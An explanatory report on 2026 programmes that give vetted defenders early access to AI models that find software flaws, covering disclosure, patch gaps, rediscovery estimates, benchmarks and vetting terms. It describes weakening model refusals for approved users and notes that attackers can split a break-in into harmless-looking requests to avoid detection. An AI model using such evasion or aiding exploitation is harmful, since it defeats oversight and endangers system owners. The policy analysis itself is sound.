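# Giving banks, infrastructure operators and other defenders early access to AI that finds software flaws

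## What these access programmes are and how software flaws get fixed

Banks, power grids, hospitals and telephone networks run on software, and all sizeable software contains mistakes. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in the code or its configuration that an attacker can use to do harm. In 2026 several AI companies had models that could find flaws in large bodies of code, and they let selected organisations use those models but did not release them to the public. Through an access programme, an AI company gives chosen defenders a model, or permissions on a model, that other customers cannot have. A restricted model is the model provided this way, and it may just be a version of a public model that refuses fewer requests.

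The best-known programme is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, started on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. All of them could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release generally. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced its own pilot two months earlier, on 5 February, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May OpenAI added Daybreak, a broader offering that used the same permission levels, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

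Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only through Glasswing, whereas OpenAI mostly varied how readily a model refuses. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a flaw that was already public. If an ordinary user asks for a working attack to use in testing, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. It writes the attack for a vetted defender but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is open to fewer organisations, will run it. OpenAI trained this first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for common defensive work with the main models, and Daybreak Red, for specialised models.

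A company can also offer access to a restricted model through a product. Since 21 August, Anthropic's business customers have been able to scan code they own with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but have no direct access to the model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

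### The life of a flaw

OpenBSD is a free operating system with a reputation for tight security, and many firewalls run it. About 27 years ago, its programmers wrote the code that handles selective acknowledgements, the messages a computer sends to confirm which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code failed to reject certain invalid messages, so an attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

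For most of its existence this flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. An attacker who finds a zero-day first is in the strongest position, because nobody can install a fix and few defenders know what to look for. Old software can still contain undiscovered flaws. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs depend on, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

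In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to scan operating systems, and it found the OpenBSD flaw. A possible flaw found by a model is at first only a candidate finding. Someone has to triage these candidates, which means reproducing each one, judging whether it is real and how severe it is, and deciding which to deal with first. A candidate that a reviewer confirms is called a true positive.

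An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, which is a working method of using it. A few pieces of data were enough to exploit the OpenBSD flaw, but browsers and modern operating systems have several layers of protection, so attackers often have to combine flaws that achieve little on their own. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comparison that Anthropic ran on known flaws in Firefox. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

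Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers, the people responsible for the software, before it told the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. By convention, the finder publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives the maintainer time to write a fix and users time to install it. It protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and an attacker may find it independently. This becomes more likely as more people run similar models on the same code. For flaws still unfixed in April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the written details. These let it prove later what it had known without revealing the flaws in the meantime.

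A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Willison traced OpenBSD's patch in the public source code to a single added condition, which skips the invalid acknowledgement. OpenBSD released the patch on 25 March 2026 with a one-sentence notice of what had been wrong. Attackers can read such a notice too, and even without one, anybody can compare the old code with the new and work out where the weakness was. Anthropic published its own account on 7 April, thirteen days after the patch and well short of the customary 45.

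Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Software makers, users and security tools can all use the record's number to identify the same flaw. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's genuine website.

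Flaws also carry a severity rating, commonly critical, high, medium or low, though some companies use their own terms. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists 16 Windows flaws that the company's engineers found with AI. It rates four as Critical, all of which let a remote attacker run code on the machine. It rates flaws that only crash the machine as Important. A rating describes the flaw in general, so it can mislead about the risk to a particular computer. An attacker can trigger one of the four Critical flaws with just two packets of data, but only on a machine configured to accept a certain kind of encrypted connection.

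Attackers are known to have used only a small share of recorded flaws. An analyst at the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 public disclosures in 2026 by mid-November and 1,363 flaws with known real-world exploitation, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). The count of exploited flaws is a minimum because some attacks go unnoticed, but the known share is small enough that defenders spend much of their effort deciding what to fix first.

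A patch protects users only once they install it, and the time between its publication and installation is called the patch gap. During this gap, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. They only need an exploit, which the new models make quicker and cheaper to write. Users can limit their exposure until they install the patch by changing settings or filtering suspicious traffic. They also have a reason to test patches before installing them, because hurried patching probably contributed to the outages that hit airlines, workplaces and online banking in November 2026.

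### What changed in 2026

Finding and exploiting serious flaws used to take expertise that few people had, which protected a lot of weak code. Early AI-written flaw reports did little to change this. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, described months of obviously wrong reports, followed by a sudden switch to good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. Willison collected both accounts in April.

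Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to its general ability to write and reason about code, so a company that is only trying to build a better programming assistant may end up with the same capability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that within six to twelve months many other developers would have Mythos-class models, meaning models about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

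Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model code, tools and instructions and collects its findings. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, runs more than 100 specialised AI agents. Some propose possible flaws, and others debate them or try to trigger them. Using only generally available models, MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public test of 1,507 tasks. The next-best entry scored 83.1%. Withholding one model therefore does not withhold the whole capability. But in the version of the test Microsoft ran, the system is given the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw. The score therefore measures how well MDASH reproduces known flaws, which is easier than discovering new ones.

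The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to repair them or from someone planning a break-in. Granting every such request would help intruders, but a model that refused them all would be of little use to programmers. AI companies responded by considering who is asking and giving defenders access first, so that they could repair software before attackers had comparable tools.

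By June the leading companies were converging on this approach, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, from the same generation, to approved users. Fable 5 passed risky security requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that is still limited to vetted organisations.

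### Makers, operators and independent researchers

How a recipient can use early access depends on its relationship to the code. Makers of widely used software can fix it themselves, and one fix reaches everyone who installs the update. Most of Glasswing's launch partners are in this group, as are many of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added in June. For most of the organisations added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, are also makers, but they often depend on volunteers. Anthropic found that companies fixing their own code moved faster than open-source projects, where reports must go through coordinated disclosure to maintainers who have little time.

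Operators are organisations that run an essential service such as banking, power, water, health care or communications. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Citi and Goldman Sachs among the early participants in Trusted Access for Cyber. An operator can repair programs its own staff wrote and correct its own settings. But much of its software comes from outside suppliers, and it often cannot change that software because it lacks the source code, the legal right or the specialists.

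A restricted model may even widen the gap between the flaws defenders know about and those they can fix. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine compiled software, the form in which most commercial programs arrive, without the source code. A bank or water company could use it to find a flaw in a product it bought, but would still have to report the flaw, protect the system as best it can and wait for the supplier's patch. Smaller operators also have few staff and small budgets, which is the stated reason for the $1 billion in subsidised access and support in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

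Independent security researchers look for flaws in software that they neither make nor depend on to run a service. They report what they find, often for a bug bounty, a payment that a company offers for valid reports. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) treats them as a separate group from the firms that received Mythos Preview and from attackers. Researchers can examine code whose makers have no access to a restricted model. They are also harder to tell from attackers, since both probe software that belongs to someone else. OpenAI's early grants went partly to Calif and Trail of Bits, two firms that pair AI models with human specialists. By contrast, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists governments, infrastructure operators and core technology platforms as priorities for the first stage of Google's Fairwind Program, but not independent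 researchers.

Some organisations fall into more than one group. A large bank both writes and runs software, and a security company such as CrowdStrike makes products that monitor other firms' networks.

### Main events of 2026

Google and Microsoft introduced their own restricted models during the summer. Google announced a small, inexpensive model for governments and trusted partners (Popa and Flynn, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, 2026). Microsoft offered MAI-Cyber-1-Flash through an existing process for vetting customers (Axios, *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026).

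Anthropic's programme was interrupted on 12 June, when the company disabled its two newest models for all customers, for reasons given in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that selected organisations were regaining access. In October, Anthropic reorganised its permissions into three tiers (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026).

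| Date in 2026 | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI |
| 7 April | Anthropic launches Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 7 May | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI |
| 11 May | OpenAI announces Daybreak | Engadget |
| 12 May | Microsoft announces a private preview of MDASH | Microsoft |
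| 22 May | Anthropic publishes Glasswing's first results | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic announces Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Axios |
| 12 June | A US directive leads Anthropic to disable both models | Anthropic |
| Late June | Anthropic begins restoring Mythos access | Moon |
| 21 July | Google introduces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Popa and Flynn |
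| 27 July | Microsoft unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Axios |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber and two Daybreak tiers | OpenAI |
| 21 August | Anthropic adds Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product | Anthropic |
| 2 September | Google launches the Fairwind Program | Flynn |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program | The Hacker News |
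| November | Outages hit airlines, workplaces and online banking | The Straits Times |

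## Deciding whether defenders should get the model first

A company that has trained a model with strong hacking skills can release it to everyone, release it with safeguards, give it to defenders first, or hold it back. It can also combine these options, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Full release gives the model to every defender, including small organisations and independent researchers whom no company would think to invite. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, while Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. Full release also lets outsiders test the maker's claims. But attackers get the model on the same day, and defenders have to deal with every flaw because an attacker needs only one that is unfixed.

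Releasing the model with safeguards keeps most of the public benefit if the company can stop attackers without stopping defenders. This is difficult because both make the same requests. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards for a Mythos-class model and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it announced Fable 5, which can fall back to a weaker model. This means Anthropic doesn't have to judge each user's intentions, but honest security staff also get the weaker model unless they have special permission.

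Holding the model back prevents customers from misusing it. It also leaves existing flaws in place, and the protection ends once a rival releases something similar. This option makes the most sense for a company that is far ahead of its rivals or expects them to hold back too.

Giving defenders the model first is meant to let them repair flaws before attackers have the same ability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes Glasswing as a differential access programme, which means it favours defenders in who gets a capability, how early and at what strength. The main argument for differential access is that attacks are faster than repairs. An attacker can use a new exploit within hours, but a repair has to pass through a reviewer, a maintainer and every user who installs the patch, so if both sides start on the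 same day, the attacker usually finishes first. A repair also works against attackers who found the flaw without AI. The main arguments against it are that it helps only the defenders a company chooses and that it leaves an important defensive tool under one company's control.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose that defenders with early access find N severe flaws and fix a share f of them in time, and that attackers would otherwise have found each flaw with probability r. The number of attacks the head start forestalls is then about

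N × f × r

"In time" means that users have installed the patch before an attacker would have found the flaw. For example, if N = 1,000 and r = 0.2, fixing 12% of the flaws in time prevents 1,000 × 0.12 × 0.2 = 24 attacks, while fixing 80% prevents 160. If defenders still fixed 12% in time, they would have to find nearly 6,700 flaws to prevent 160 attacks. Fixing therefore matters as much as finding. A low f is realistic, since by 22 May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

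The formula assumes that defenders fix flaws without knowing which ones attackers will find. With r = 0.2, attackers would find about 200 of the 1,000 flaws. If defenders could identify those 200, their 120 repairs would prevent 120 attacks instead of 24. The formula also counts one attack per flaw, although a single flaw in popular software can lead to thousands of break-ins. It also leaves out attacks that happen because a patch has drawn attention to a flaw.

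### How often two people find the same flaw

Long before AI models could find flaws, security researchers were arguing about how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw as a researcher. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasoned that if hunting for flaws made software safer, the supply of flaws would shrink and discoveries would slow. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a public database, both in individual operating systems and in groups of flaws introduced in the same year. Of the four year groups, only the one from 1999 showed a clear decline. On the reading most favourable to flaw hunting, half of the flaws were still undiscovered after 2.5 years, and the data also fitted no decline at all. With so many flaws left, an attacker would rarely find the one a researcher had just found.

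Rescorla then compared the cost of keeping quiet with the cost of telling the software maker. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv the cost of attacks by someone who finds it and keeps it secret. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

At r = 0.2, secret attacks would have to do more than four times as much damage as public ones, while at r = 0.5 they would only have to do more damage. Rescorla thought secret attacks were unlikely to do so much extra damage, since an attacker who uses a flaw widely reveals it.

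The condition is easier to meet when users patch quickly, because C_pub falls. Rescorla noted an exception for flaws that an owner can repair without publishing anything. A bank that fixes a program only it runs reveals nothing to attackers, so even a small r can justify the work. The case for early access is therefore strongest for software that an organisation both writes and runs.

A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* challenged the claim that rediscovery was rare. Ozment searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder, and used the finders' reports or emails to confirm that they had worked independently. Of the 182 credited flaws, 14 had confirmed independent finders. Ozment suggested several causes of rediscovery, including that finders use similar tools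 and rush to look for more examples whenever somebody discovers a new type of flaw.

The supply of flaws also shrank in at least one carefully maintained system. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* traced 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005 to the versions that introduced them, and 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and a statistical model estimated that about two thirds of all such flaws had been found. Progress was slow, though, with half of the reported older flaws taking at least 2.6 years to find. The study also didn't measure how hard people were searching, so part of the fall in reports could reflect waning interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years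 of Firefox data, and concluded that both programs became more secure with time.

However, the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 had been in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards. Software can seem nearly free of flaws to people using one method and still contain flaws that a better method finds.

Two larger studies appeared in 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 exploits and the flaws they used. The data came from a private group that served as a stand-in for a government hacking team. Ablon measured how many of the flaws the group held became public in a given period because someone else had found them. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used software makers' records and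 counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. For Chrome and Android, they included only flaws of high or critical severity. An early version of the study wrongly included duplicates generated by Google's own testing system, and correcting this lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The table applies the formula to their figures and Ozment's, with N = 1,000 and f = 0.8.

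| Study | Flaws examined | Period in which a second finder could appear | Share found again | Attacks forestalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon | Private group's collection | 90 days | 0.87% | 7 |
| Ablon | Private group's collection | 1 year | 5.7% | 46 |
| Ozment | 182 in Microsoft products | Until the patch | 7.7% | 62 |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | Until the patch | 10.8% | 86 |
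| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | Until the patch | 21.9% | 175 |

The results differ by a factor of 25, partly because the studies measured different things. Many people hunt for flaws in Chrome and Android, often for a reward, and report what they find. The private group kept its flaws secret, and Ablon's method counted a second finder only if the flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries that find a flaw and also keep it secret, which this method does not quite capture. The software makers' records miss these adversaries too, because attackers do not report what they find. The records also end when the patch appears, so they miss anyone who would have found the flaw later. Over the full 14 years of the RAND data, the share of flaws found again reached 40%.

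### Whether AI models find the same flaws

The people in these studies had different skills and habits. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, r should be higher, for the reason Ozment gave about similar tools. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which an outsider and Google's automated testing system found the same flaw, and argued that attackers are likely to adopt any widely available tool.

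In 2026, AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, tested which of Anthropic's showcased results cheaper models could reproduce. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the one function containing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, along with some background on the code. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem, while another classed the code as robust.

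After a reader's challenge, Fort also showed models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called the code safe every time, and three models reported a flaw every time. This weakens the first result, because a model that calls most code flawed will also be right when the code is flawed.

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, ran a harder version of the test. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five public models the entire file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. No attempt produced a complete and correct finding. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the right function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight attempts. Much of the difficulty is therefore in knowing where to look. A good harness can help with that, and so can ordinary software. Semgrep got better results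 when a conventional program first picked out suspicious places for the model to examine, and attackers can build such tools too.

Different models also had different strengths. Given the whole OpenBSD file, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right function in all eight attempts and Opus 4.6 in none. Given the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 pointed to the right function seven times and Qwen once. If that pattern is common, an attacker with one model will miss some of the flaws a defender finds with another, which keeps r low.

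A later search of FreeBSD seems to support this but is weaker evidence. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE found three more flaws after Anthropic had finished its scan, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed them. Anthropic's search was therefore incomplete, but we can't tell how much the two systems overlap in what they find, because maintainers had fixed the showcase flaw before AISLE looked.

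Results from the data-transfer tool curl suggest more overlap. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests this is because earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos could. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and most software that banks and utilities run has been checked far less.

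To measure r directly, two teams would need to search the same unrepaired code with different models, without sharing results, and count the flaws both found. None of these tests did that. Still, r seems more likely to be above the older estimates than below them, because many more people can now search for flaws and their tools are more alike.

### Independent tests of hacking ability

The value of a head start also depends on how much better the restricted model is than the models attackers already have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Without human help, an AI agent must get through several machines, exploiting one weakness after another until it reaches a goal. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first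 model to complete both of AISI's ranges. According to Epoch AI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts on the range named Cooling Tower, while every other model failed all ten. The journalist Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Two newer tests cover only exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and leaves the usual protections on. It awards points for 16 steps towards full control, so partial success also counts. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with the usual protections off. A model succeeds only if it can run code of its choice, which it proves by retrieving secret text. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way. Mythos Preview led on both tests. Anthropic supported their development, so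 they are less independent of the company than AISI's ranges are.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen such tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had appeared about equal in some earlier comparisons, partly because those used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received.

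Most of these tests measure exploitation, so Epoch AI had to rely on indirect evidence to assess how well Mythos Preview finds flaws. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and anyone who spends much more on searching will find more flaws, even with an older model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. In searches, it raised fewer false alarms and rated severity more accurately, which saves reviewers time.

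For a company deciding on release, this means early access mainly gives defenders time before attackers can write exploits cheaply. Defenders can start searching for flaws without early access. Anthropic said in May that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### The objection that restriction is publicity

Calling a model too dangerous to release is also good advertising, as Willison said on the day of the launch, although he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. Others were less sure. Marcus published a comment in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complaining that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know how much humans had helped it. Fort added that the story of a uniquely powerful model could discourage organisations from using tools they already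 had. AISLE competes for the same work, so it and Anthropic each have a commercial interest in their side of the argument.

Journalists and commentators soon used Fort's test against Anthropic. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* discussed it alongside a second replication, in which Vidoc Security combined GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a freely available coding agent. The article argued that the two efforts undermined the claim that only Mythos could do such work, but did not cast doubt on its overall performance. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* replied that people were citing Fort's test for more than it had shown. Nobody had given a cheap model a large body of code, asked it to find security problems and got the same flaws back. Fort had acknowledged this in the original post. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the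 question.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploits, but it also supports the sceptics' view that finding flaws doesn't require a restricted model. If cheap public models can find these flaws, keeping Mythos from the public protects less than Anthropic suggested. But attackers can use those models too, so r is higher and defenders have even more reason to search and repair quickly. The sceptics' objection therefore weakens the case for withholding a model much more than the case for helping defenders.

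### How long the lead lasts

In June, Anthropic predicted that many rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate put the model seven months ahead of the trend in April, so the trend would reach the same level in November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Neither is a forecast of when an attacker will get such a model, because a rival might restrict its model too, and an attacker might steal one.

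A six-month head start is long enough for two consecutive 90-day disclosure periods. That is useful for a maintainer with a list of confirmed flaws, but short for an operator that has to wait for a supplier's patch and then test it. Each stronger restricted model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, may also give its users a new head start on flaws that earlier models missed.

Open-weight models limit how long defenders' head start can last. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or modify a copy. In tests that Fort ran in April, Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the FreeBSD flaw and explained much of the OpenBSD one, but it also reported a flaw every time it was given the repaired FreeBSD code. GPT-OSS-120b, another open-weight model, did best on both the OpenBSD flaw and the repaired code. By April, then,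 freely downloadable models could already help an attacker analyse a suspicious piece of code. Fort did not test whether they could search a whole program or build a working attack unaided, and later models may do better.

A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back or see what people do with their copies. Defenders can also download open-weight models and use them to scan their own software. The flaws these scans find are among those that attackers are most likely to find next, so the results can help defenders decide what to fix first.

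## Choosing who gets access and on what terms

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave early access to organisations whose software mattered to the most people, while OpenAI let security professionals apply for it and checked who they were. By December the two companies' programmes had become much more alike.

### How Anthropic chose Glasswing's members

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, from more than 15 countries, to Glasswing's original 50 or so. It chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimates that in most cases such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first group had included few organisations from power, water, health care, communications and hardware, so Anthropic added more from those industries. Many of the new members make software that other organisations rely on. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times,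 named Samsung and NATO among the new members.

The figure of 100 million applied only to most of the new members, so it was not a minimum, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. The criterion also measures only what is at stake, so a company with a huge number of users and a slow release process would rank high but might still fix few flaws before attackers found them.

New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model. Members also had usage credits from the $100 million that Anthropic had promised. Beyond such credits, AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. In June, Mythos 5 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The public model, Fable 5, cost the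 same, so approved users paid no surcharge. Anthropic now charges from $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. At those prices, a search that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs

100 × $8 + 10 × $40 = $1,200

A harness with many agents may read the same code dozens of times, so a thorough search of a large program can cost far more than reading it once.

Open-source groups got extra help. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, and in August set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects fix flaws. When OpenAI launched its own programme in February, it committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

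### How applicants join OpenAI's programme

In April OpenAI began extending Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted to use clear, objective criteria, mainly proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time. Individuals could verify themselves online, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI later let administrators apply on their company's behalf from within its products.

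An individual needs a paid plan and must be at least 18. Before the identity check, the applicant must turn on stricter account security and register at least one hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a secret nobody can copy from it. This protects the account even if someone tricks its owner into revealing a password. A passkey stored on a phone does not count as a hardware key, but the applicant may keep one as another way to log in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Biometric Update reported that the applicant then shows a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device.

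A company applying to OpenAI for access describes itself and its intended use, and the person applying on its behalf shows a government ID. The company also accepts a contract with OpenAI that limits use to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the company's own staff. The contract permits malware analysis, research on flaws and planning for authorised attack tests. It prohibits unauthorised access, theft of passwords or data, and attacks that knock a service offline. The company may not share its login details or resell access, and it must report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

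OpenAI may suspend or end a company's access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary. A bank's lawyers will probably spend most of their review of the application on the liability clause. If somebody uses the company's login details in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the company has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on its liability do not apply.

Individuals lose access if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a registered hardware key. They then have to verify their identity again and may not be approved. OpenAI also removed some individuals from the programme because of a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Rejected applicants therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the objective criteria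 it promised.

### What a model with fewer refusals changes

When someone sends a security request to one of OpenAI's public models, an automated filter may block it, or the model itself may decline because of how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI relaxed the filters on GPT-5.5 for approved users and considered this enough for most defensive work. It had gone further with GPT-5.4-Cyber by training the model itself to refuse less and to analyse compiled software.

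These versions matter most to penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. If a model refuses to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw, the owner may not know how urgent the repair is. Some safeguards remain after approval, so the model can still refuse legitimate requests.

In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less and to be better at finding zero-days and combining exploits, according to The Hacker News (2026). Approved users therefore get a model that is more capable as well as less restricted, so a mistaken approval does more harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had complained that leading models often refused their requests. Days before the release, OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities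 in safety tests.

### Why access is tighter where the company cannot see usage

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A bank has good reason to want one because its prompts may contain private code and the answers may describe unfixed flaws. But an attacker can split a break-in into requests that each look harmless, and the AI company has trouble seeing the pattern if it keeps no records.

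In April OpenAI warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on its cyber models, especially if they reached the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know little about who the user is or what the work is for. Anthropic initially excluded zero-retention customers from its verification programme, according to the application form, *Cyber Use Case*.

Both companies have since found ways to admit some of these customers. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, but eligible customers who already have zero retention can stay on it. The company is also preparing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and runs automated safety checks on it there. OpenAI requires zero-retention customers to set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model.

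### From restricted models to restricted permissions

Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, Mythos Preview, but in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use it as Fable, but only approved users can have it do the security work that Fable's safeguards block.

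In Anthropic's own tests, the public model Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on the CVE Rediscovery benchmark with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 78.3%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Keeping Mythos 5.1 private would therefore have protected very little if Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 without its safeguards.

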